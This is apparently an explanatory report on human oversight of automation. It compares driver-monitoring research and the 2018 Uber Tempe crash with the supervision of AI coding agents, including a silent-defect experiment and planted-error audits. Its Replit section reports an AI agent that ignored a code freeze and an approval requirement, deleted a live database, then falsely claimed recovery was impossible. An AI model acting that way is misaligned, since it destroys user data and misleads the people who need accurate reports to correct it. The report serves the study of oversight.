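The sensitive setting catches 19 more lapses but also gives 122 more false alarms. If the driver responds to 90% of correct warnings at the original setting, the system ends about 68 lapses. If the false alarms at the sensitive setting reduce the driver's response rate to 60% of correct warnings, the system ends 57. The sensitive setting ends more lapses than the original only if the driver still responds to at least 72% of its correct warnings.

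Most researchers who design monitoring algorithms treat the two errors as equally bad. DiMatteo and colleagues would weight them by expected cost. A missed lapse costs its probability, times the chance of a crash while the driver is inattentive, times the average cost of a crash. A false alarm costs its probability, times the chance that it finally teaches the driver to ignore warnings, times the average cost of a crash. The ratio of the first cost to the second is β, which they use to score a monitor:

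F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

If the errors are equally serious, β is 1 and the example's original setting scores higher, with 0.73 against 0.54 for the sensitive setting. If a missed lapse is five times as serious, the sensitive setting scores higher, with 0.90 against 0.76.

The cost formula for a missed lapse includes the chance that an inattentive driver crashes, but the one for a false alarm assumes that a driver who has learned to ignore warnings will crash. This exaggerates the cost of false alarms. But a driver who starts ignoring warnings may do so for months, while a missed lapse may last only seconds. Engineers would need data on both before they could choose β with any confidence.

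Timing creates a similar problem. A contact at SmartEye, which makes driver-monitoring systems, told Carsten and colleagues that warnings after two seconds of looking away annoyed truck drivers. The researchers suggest three seconds, while carmakers have pushed for longer. More data about the driver can reduce both kinds of error, but processing it takes time. DiMatteo and colleagues describe work in which adding data raised accuracy from about 62% to 92% but made the estimates less frequent, so a crash could happen between two of them.

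Drivers get many warnings that they could reasonably consider unfair. In the Autopilot study, about half of the first-stage warnings appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Some of these drivers were probably still inattentive, but they may have thought they were already doing what the warning required.

DiMatteo and colleagues want a warning that people can't learn to ignore. They suggest that the car hand back part of the driving, for example by announcing that it will soon turn off cruise control and waiting for the driver to confirm. The idea comes from aviation. The NTSB found that inadequate attention had played a major role in 31 of 37 serious US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, and designers later gave pilots more to do. Accidents then declined, though other safety improvements may also have contributed. DiMatteo and colleagues admit they have trouble thinking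 of suitable techniques for cars, because drivers have less training than pilots and much less time in an emergency.

### Gaze, hazard detection and crashes

Compliance improved most clearly, since the Autopilot drivers let fewer warnings escalate. There is less evidence that monitoring makes people watch the road, and Autopilot's first warning briefly drew drivers' eyes away from it. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage warning, but only 56% while it was active, because many looked at the central display where it appeared. The share returned to 74% afterwards. Between the first and fourth weeks, glances at anything other than the road or the display increased by nine percentage points in the periods around these warnings.

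Warnings that respond to gaze may do better. The very long glances away in the first Volvo test-track experiment did not recur in the second, which added reminders, although a manual about the car's limits may also have helped.

Fewer long glances away from the road should make it easier to respond in time. Carsten and colleagues describe a test-track study of Autopilot by Yang and colleagues (2021), in which drivers who had been looking away for a long time took longer to respond when the car asked them to take over. Three did not respond at all. In a silent failure, the car makes no such request. The Volvo experiment also showed that drivers may fail to act even when their eyes are on the road.

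None of these studies shows that better monitoring reduces crashes. Researchers would have to compare the crash rates of cars that differ only in their monitoring, over a very large number of miles. Tesla's recall came close to allowing this, because one update changed the warnings in about two million cars that were otherwise the same. A useful analysis would compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after each car received the update, and account for any other software changes Tesla made in the same period.

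## How the attention of people supervising agents could be measured

Where people look is a weaker sign of attention when they are reviewing an agent's work than when they are driving. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds isn't watching the road, and a camera can often detect this. A reviewer can look at the right line of code without asking whether it is correct, or work out that it is wrong while looking out of the window. Clicking "approve", like nudging a steering wheel, shows only that the person was there.

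### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible signs of attention. Its 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Smart glasses tracked their eyes, a watch recorded heart and breathing signals, and software logged their typing, tests and messages to the agent.

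The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They did three tasks, one of each kind, saw their results, and then did three more.

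In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but running the supplied example again might not.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Success depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who said they had more experience with AI agents did no better than those with less.

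The improvement in the second round may be partly due to suspicion. One participant expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, then suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

### Confidence, gaze and time

The table compares the silent defects that participants fixed with those they did not.

| Measure | Fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
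| Confidence, second round (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Asking supervisors how confident they are would reveal little. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and not the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave themselves low ones. Employees could also easily inflate these ratings if their employer used them to judge performance.

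Gaze was not a reliable marker of success. Across all participants, people had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute when they fixed the defect than when they didn't. But the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once had more fixations per minute when they succeeded. These figures don't show which lines of code people looked at, so a finer measure might be more reliable. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that researchers have used eye tracking to study how and why airport baggage screeners miss threats. But a fault in code may be a missing condition, which people can't look at the way they can look at a gun in an X-ray image.

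The heart and breathing measurements did not separate successes from failures either. They mostly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on.

Time on task and pauses in typing did separate them. People who stop typing may be reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. But the measurements cover the whole task, including the time people spend fixing a defect and testing the fix after they find it. Some of the extra time is therefore probably a result of noticing the defect, and people may spend some of the pauses waiting for the agent to rewrite its code.

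Time spent on a task is also a poor measure of attention when the tasks differ. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, which almost everyone got wrong, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, which most got right.

### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person got towards finding the silent defect.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
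| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |
| Total | 71 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did something beyond the required checks, so few of these failures resemble a driver reading a phone. The most common problem was a check that could not have exposed the defect. The five people who had the evidence on their screens and did not recognize it were more like the drivers on Volvo's test track who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

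### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct piece of work came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's scrutiny and that a single success weakened it. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

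This explanation is less convincing because participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. One correct answer seems unlikely to make people far less careful than they were before the failure. The six people in that group may have been unusual, or the 9% may be largely due to chance.

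The experiment also can't show whether people check less as agents become more reliable, because every participant's agent produced faulty code in four of six tasks. Someone whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious and might miss more faults. Professional developers might miss fewer, because they usually know their own software and have more to lose. One participant said the tasks felt "low stakes" and did not seem worth much effort. The tasks were also far too short to produce a vigilance decrement.

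### Review time, overrides and questions

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organizations monitor how people supervise agents, and list several signs of declining scrutiny. One is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Another is that reviews take no longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.

The experiment gives this some support, as long as an employer compares a person's reviews with that person's past reviews of similar work. Even then, a shorter review may just be more efficient, as it may have been for Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

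The override rate is how often a supervisor disagrees with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a decline over time, or as the work gets more complex, could be a sign that the supervisor is becoming more acquiescent. But the rate also changes when the agent improves, just as the approval rates of Claude Code users do. An employer can tell acquiescence from improvement only by finding out how many mistakes the agent made.

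Their third measure is whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise. They reason that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. That may be true, but someone who keeps asking questions may still be reviewing poorly. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "this did not work, fix this".

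The experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants went beyond the required checks in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. An employer who only counted checks would have missed this improvement.

It would be better to measure whether the checks were good. The researchers could judge this because they knew what was wrong with the code, but two of them who independently classified a sample of participants' messages and tests still agreed only 75% of the time. An employer who doesn't know where the faults are can't make that judgement, which is an argument for adding some deliberately.

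### Planted errors at airports

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether the supervisor notices them, and using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. This is the most direct of the measures they list because it estimates how often supervisors miss errors.

Many airports already do something similar with the screeners who inspect X-ray images of baggage. Threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Screeners also get a message when they miss a planted image, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

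The planted images are supposed to improve screening as well as measure it. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Planted images make threats appear more often and give screeners regular feedback.

The largest body of data comes from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A score one standard deviation higher on planted images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with the average pass rate of 79%, that would mean a rise to about 85%.

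This is good evidence that planted errors can identify people who are better at finding real ones. But detection rates for planted errors overstate how good those people are, because screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted images should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. They had no comparison group without planted images, so they could not test whether the system makes screeners more vigilant.

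One reason for the gap may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it added one to a bag. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

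Code reviewers could likewise learn to recognize planted errors by their style. A company could reduce this risk by planting mistakes that its agents have made before.

The score also depends on which errors the company plants. If it planted only faults like the refund error, it might conclude that its reviewers catch three-quarters of faults, even though they might catch only one in twelve faults like the timetable error. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, the overseer's ability, and having a workable way to intervene. A reviewer may therefore miss a planted error because they were tired, but also because the fault was obscure or they didn't know the programming language.

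### How many planted errors are enough

A few planted errors say little about one person, because luck plays a large part. If a reviewer truly catches a share p of errors and the company plants n of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table shows the margin for a reviewer who truly catches 60%.

| Planted errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 percentage points |
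| 50 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 |

With 20 planted errors, this reviewer could easily score anywhere from about 40% to 80%. About one in eight such reviewers would catch fewer than half by chance. Detecting a decline is harder, because both the earlier and later scores are uncertain. A company would need nearly 400 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%.

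The airport data lead to similar numbers by another route. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance instead of chance. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, and recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for an individual. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

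kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the first six months of data, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 planted images per screener. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four times as many images would raise the reliability to 2.8 / 3.1, or about 0.9.

By the last six months, it took 189 images to reach 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, and no screener had seen that many. Average scores had risen until most screeners were near the maximum, so it was hard to tell them apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or grown familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when average scores approach 90%.

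How quickly a company could collect enough data depends on the supervisor's job. If 3% of the items a person reviews are planted errors, someone who answers 300 permission prompts a day would see 100 planted errors in about 11 working days. Someone who reviews 20 code changes a day would need about eight months, and both the agent and the reviewer might change in that time. For code review, it makes more sense to measure a team. Twenty reviewers who each see five planted errors would provide enough data for a reasonable estimate of how much the team misses, but not enough to rank its members.

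### False alarms

A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so a company also needs to know how often reviewers reject good work. The airport's system could not measure this, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid.

The two rates can be combined into a measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors caught, F is the share of good work rejected, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of planted errors but rejects 40% of good changes, while another catches 70% and rejects 5%. The first catches more errors, but the second is better at telling good work from bad, with a d′ of about 2.2 compared with 1.5.

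### The costs of measuring supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to evaluate employees instead of supporting them. Airports already use such data to evaluate security screeners. Under EU rules, screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a minimum must retrain, and Riz à Porta and colleagues report that many airports let them resume screening only after they pass a test. Some airports also reward or penalize screeners for their scores. Similar treatment could be very unfair to a reviewer whose score is based on only 20 planted errors.

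Attaching consequences to a measure also gives people a reason to game it. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. A reviewer could inflate their recorded review time by leaving a window open during lunch, or ask the agent a stock question about every change. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, unless reviewers learn to recognize which errors are planted or warn each other about them.

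Planting errors can also mislead people who aren't trying to game the test. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe when the system tells them it contains no planted image. Similarly, a programmer who flags a strange change and learns that it wasn't a test might stop worrying about it, even though that is the change that needs attention. Airports can counter this with covert tests that use real objects.

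The most serious practical difference from airport screening is that a missed test can itself cause harm. The planted gun exists only on the screener's display, so missing it puts no weapon on the plane. A company can test responses to permission prompts almost as safely by showing a harmful command and refusing to run it whatever the person answers. But if a reviewer approves a code change with a planted fault, the fault enters the shared software, and other programmers or agents may build on it before it is removed. The company could withdraw the change as soon as the reviewer approves it, or run the test on a separate copy of the software, but reviewers may notice that they are working on a copy.

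Testing someone who watches an agent work on a live system is even harder, because the agent would have to do something wrong in front of them. The Volvo researchers faced the same difficulty, so they used a test track and an inflatable car.

Audits can measure attention without planted mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people re-examine past decisions to see how many real mistakes got through. But real mistakes may be scarce. If 2% of approved changes contain a fault that the reviewer missed, an auditor who checks 100 of them and misses nothing will find about two.

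## Time, context and reversibility when a person has to intervene

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. A driver may have to do all of this in a few seconds. Someone supervising an agent often has much longer, but may need that time just to find out what the agent has done.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, but it was still in development. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, therefore sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like the driver of a Level 2 car.

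The table shows the last six seconds, as reconstructed in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches its classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
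| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

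The system had more than five seconds of data about Herzberg but did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms, and relied on the operator to act if the danger was real. But the system sounded an alert only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to act on. About 19 minutes earlier, Vasquez had taken three seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging.

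While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that she had put her phone there, and her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers disputed this and said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

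The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The estimate is a range because the car was coming out of a bend when its sensors first detected her, and drivers in a bend don't usually look outside their own lane.

### Uber's part in the crash

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's standard automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, without any help from the driver. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these are best-case results.

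Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another logged events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which let Uber run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second operator could have spotted a hazard, and that their presence reminded the driver of the job.

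A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked on Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but one operator's behaviour can't show how much of the distraction came from the automation. The case is better evidence about Uber, which had several ways to prevent the crash that did not depend on Vasquez's attention and had switched off or weakened most of them. After the crash, it restored Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay and put two operators in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the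 crash, a later version of its software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

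The criminal case was narrower. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer had argued Uber made such a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the Benavides verdict does, because that verdict also held the carmaker responsible.

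### How long drivers need to regain control

Takeover time is usually the time between a car's request for help and the driver's first action. Vasquez took three seconds earlier in the trip, but that was a routine handover with no obstacle ahead. Drivers who have looked away for a long time tend to need longer, as researchers found when they tested Autopilot on a track.

A short takeover time doesn't mean the driver has regained control. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know which lane is free. The car also needs time to slow down. Tests at the crash site showed that Uber's car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph.

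Even a short delay in braking can affect how bad a crash is. When the car left the bend in Tempe, it was 243 feet from the point of impact. If the driver had taken three seconds to start braking, the car would have travelled about 195 feet in that time and, even with full braking, reached Herzberg's position at roughly 25 mph. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend could have stopped in time.

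Takeover times measured after an alert also underestimate how long drivers need when the system fails silently. The alert tells the driver that something is wrong, so these times leave out how long it takes to notice the problem without one. On Volvo's test track, drivers had about three seconds to notice the obstacle, realize that the car would not avoid it, and act. Many did not do so in time.

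An agent's supervisor may face a similar deadline if the agent is about to delete something or send a message. More often, nothing gets worse while the person thinks, so noticing the problem matters more than responding within seconds.

### Noticing and understanding what an agent has done

A driver can judge the road without knowing anything about the software. Vasquez only needed to see Herzberg in the road, not to know that the system kept reclassifying her. An agent's supervisor often can't judge the result independently, because a wrong result may look right to someone who doesn't know how the agent produced it.

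In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an example from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The researchers discovered the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

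The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that is hard to see. Numbering starts at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

The extra time helps the supervisor here because the researchers could find the fault and repeat the analysis, whereas a driver who fails to notice a pedestrian has no chance to look again. But the extra time helps only if somebody has a reason to check, and other people may build on the wrong result in the meantime.

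Understanding an agent's work is usually harder than understanding a hazard on the road. The supervisor has to work out whether the agent misread the goal, made a bad plan or carried out a good plan badly, and may have a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents were asked which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An agent's own summary is quicker to read but may misdescribe what the agent did. For this reason, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-State Governance* that an agent's report of success should never be enough to close a task.

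A well-chosen display can shorten this work. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to classify when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh want agent developers to provide cues like this instead of complete logs. The researcher could choose a good cue because he knew how flies walk. The graph can still miss errors, since the two lines would alternate even if every label were one frame out.

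### Choosing a response and undoing mistakes

A driver has few options, and braking is often a reasonable one, but the driver has to choose while traffic keeps moving. The supervisor of an agent has more options, such as correcting the agent, reversing part of its work or starting again, and can usually pause the agent before choosing.

Programmers also have tools for deciding whether an agent's work is acceptable. Version-control software stores earlier versions of the code and shows which lines have changed. A programmer can run the new code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect the live service, and discard it if it fails. If a fault appears after release, the programmer can often restore the previous version. Being able to reverse a wrong decision is the greatest advantage that agent supervisors have over drivers.

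But pausing an agent can do harm. If it has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, stopping it may leave both systems incomplete. Some actions also affect people or services outside the supervisor's control. Yang and colleagues classify an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible.

Suppose an agent postpones a meeting. The supervisor can change the calendar entry back, so that action is reversible. If the agent has also told everyone the new date, the supervisor can't undo the announcement but can send a correction, which makes it compensatable. A mistaken payment is also compensatable if the recipient cooperates with a refund. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, and so is sending a confidential document to a stranger.

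Yang and colleagues built an interface that labels actions in this way and shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. In a study with 37 participants, people felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more than when they used a chat interface. Participants watched replays of work the agent had already done, with the same results in both interfaces, so the study measured how people felt about recovery, not whether they caught more errors. Greater trust without better results could make people less careful.

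### The Replit database

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It ran the deletion command anyway, so Lemkin had no chance to refuse it.

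The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. LatestLY reproduces a post in which he wrote that the rollback had worked, while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. Both could be true if he started the rollback himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already explained that a rollback also reverses changes to the database.

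The deletion was reversible, but only because an earlier version still existed. It was effectively permanent for as long as Lemkin believed the agent's claim that it couldn't be reversed. He told Fortune that he now knew better and would have challenged that claim. Someone who supervises an agent with access to live data therefore needs to learn how to restore that data before anything goes wrong, and from a source other than the agent.

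A rollback can also lose good work. Replit's version discards everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. A supervisor who notices a bad change within a minute may lose almost nothing by rolling back, but one who notices after a week could lose a week of good work and might prefer to repair the damage by hand. An agent's mistakes can therefore become harder to undo the longer they go unnoticed.

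Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit also began automatically separating the development database from the live one. The separation does the most to prevent another deletion, because an agent that can access only a test copy can't delete live data, however it interprets its instructions.

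### Several agents at once

A driver supervises one car, but one person may supervise several agents. Suppose a person has five agents, each of which asks for 20 approvals an hour, and each request takes one minute to review properly. The work comes to

5 × 20 × 1 = 100 minutes of review per hour.

The supervisor can review at most 60 of the 100 requests. If the agents wait for an answer, the other 40 do no immediate harm, but an agent that works for three minutes between requests would spend about 40% of its time waiting. To keep all five agents working at full speed, the supervisor would have to cut each review to 36 seconds.

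A supervisor who can't keep up with the agents can either slow them down or check their work less carefully. A driver who can't keep up with the road can also slow down but, unlike the supervisor, can't stop in the middle of an emergency to think. Employers influence the supervisor's choice. If a company judges people by how much their agents produce, many will probably shorten their reviews.

Three agents would fill the whole hour. That estimate is optimistic, because the person may not remember what each agent is doing. If recalling the context adds 30 seconds to each review, two agents would fill the hour, and five would need 150 minutes of review per hour.

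The calculation also treats the requests as independent. Passi and Singh explain that when agents work together, one may pass incomplete information to another. A supervisor could find each request reasonable and still miss an error in the information passed between agents.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

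- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the system can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret what it is doing, including intermediate steps.
- **Control:** they can direct it, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** they can stop it, correct it or reverse its work before errors build up.

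The fourth condition depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Developers of the agents that Passi and Singh have studied concentrate on ways to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done.

In Tempe, Vasquez had most of the knowledge and control she needed. She had completed at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. She could have taken over instantly by braking or steering. She had a clear line of sight to Herzberg, but she was looking down and looked up too late to intervene. Uber's design made her inattention more dangerous because the system could go a full second after detecting an emergency without alerting her.

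Lemkin first lacked control, because his instructions didn't prevent the agent from deleting the database. He then lacked knowledge, because he didn't know that a rollback would work. Watching the agent more closely might not have helped, since a delete command can finish before a person has read it. By the time he intervened, he could recover the data only because the deletion was reversible.

The four conditions help explain why oversight failed, but they don't set a minimum for knowledge or observation. A company could give its staff a training course, a log and a stop button and claim to have met all four. It would still need to test whether staff with these resources catch mistakes in time.

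### Loss of skill

Supervisors can also become worse at intervening over the years, because people lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge warned. Bangor University raises this concern about the service Uber launched in London in September 2026 with 15 self-driving taxis. Each taxi has a safety driver, who gets less practice at driving as the system improves but may still have to take over within seconds.

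There is some evidence of this effect in medicine. Bangor University cites a 2025 study of clinicians who used AI during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel). Their detection rate for precancerous growths was 28.4% before they used AI regularly and 22.4% afterwards, when they worked without it.

An observational before-and-after comparison like this can't prove that using AI caused the decline, because the patients, the clinicians' workload or the way they did the examinations might also have changed. The figures are for clinicians working without AI, so they don't show whether patients were worse off when clinicians had its help. A clinician and an AI system could find more growths together even as the clinician became less able to find them alone.

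The ability to work alone still matters for a supervisor, though, because someone who can no longer spot a growth unaided is less able to notice when the AI has missed one. Programmers who leave most of their coding to agents could likewise become less able to catch the agents' mistakes. The colonoscopy study is only indirect evidence for this, because looking for growths on a screen is a different skill from reading code.

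A driver who has forgotten how to control a skid can't look it up during the skid, but a programmer can usually pause the agent, read the documentation or ask a colleague. This helps only if the programmer realizes that something needs checking.

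## What can replace continuous human attention

People watch reliable machines poorly and can lose the skill to take over from them. Designers can help people watch better or build systems that need less watching. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the options for cars into six solution areas. They surveyed influential research on automation in several fields and counted how many studies made recommendations in each solution area. The table adds the closest measure for AI agents.

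| Solution area | Share of studies | Closest measure for agents | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Under 5% | Isolated environments and automated checks | Close, if the work can wait for review |
| Supervise less | About 50% | Approval of consequential actions only, batch review, rotation | Close |
| Change how the role feels | Under 20% | An agent that makes suggestions while a person does the work | Loose |
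| Train, reward or select supervisors | About 50% | Training and planted errors | Close for employers, loose for private users |
| Support the supervisor's thinking | 70% or more | Recording one's own view first, reasoning prompts | Fairly close |
| Use the surrounding context | 70% or more | Prompts that show what an action will affect | Fairly close |

The percentages show what researchers recommend, which may differ from what works. The low figure for avoiding the supervisory role is unsurprising, because researchers who study how to keep supervisors attentive seldom conclude that nobody should supervise. Cabrall and colleagues nevertheless put avoiding the role first. They quote a 2018 study of Tesla drivers by Banks and colleagues, which concluded that people should keep control of at least the steering or the speed, or else leave the driving entirely to the car.

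### Google's test with its own employees

Google reached a similar conclusion after trying supervised driving. By autumn 2012, its software could drive a car in a single freeway lane, and the company wanted to know whether people outside the project would find this useful. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how employees volunteered to use self-driving Lexus cars for part of their commute. They drove to the freeway, merged and then switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

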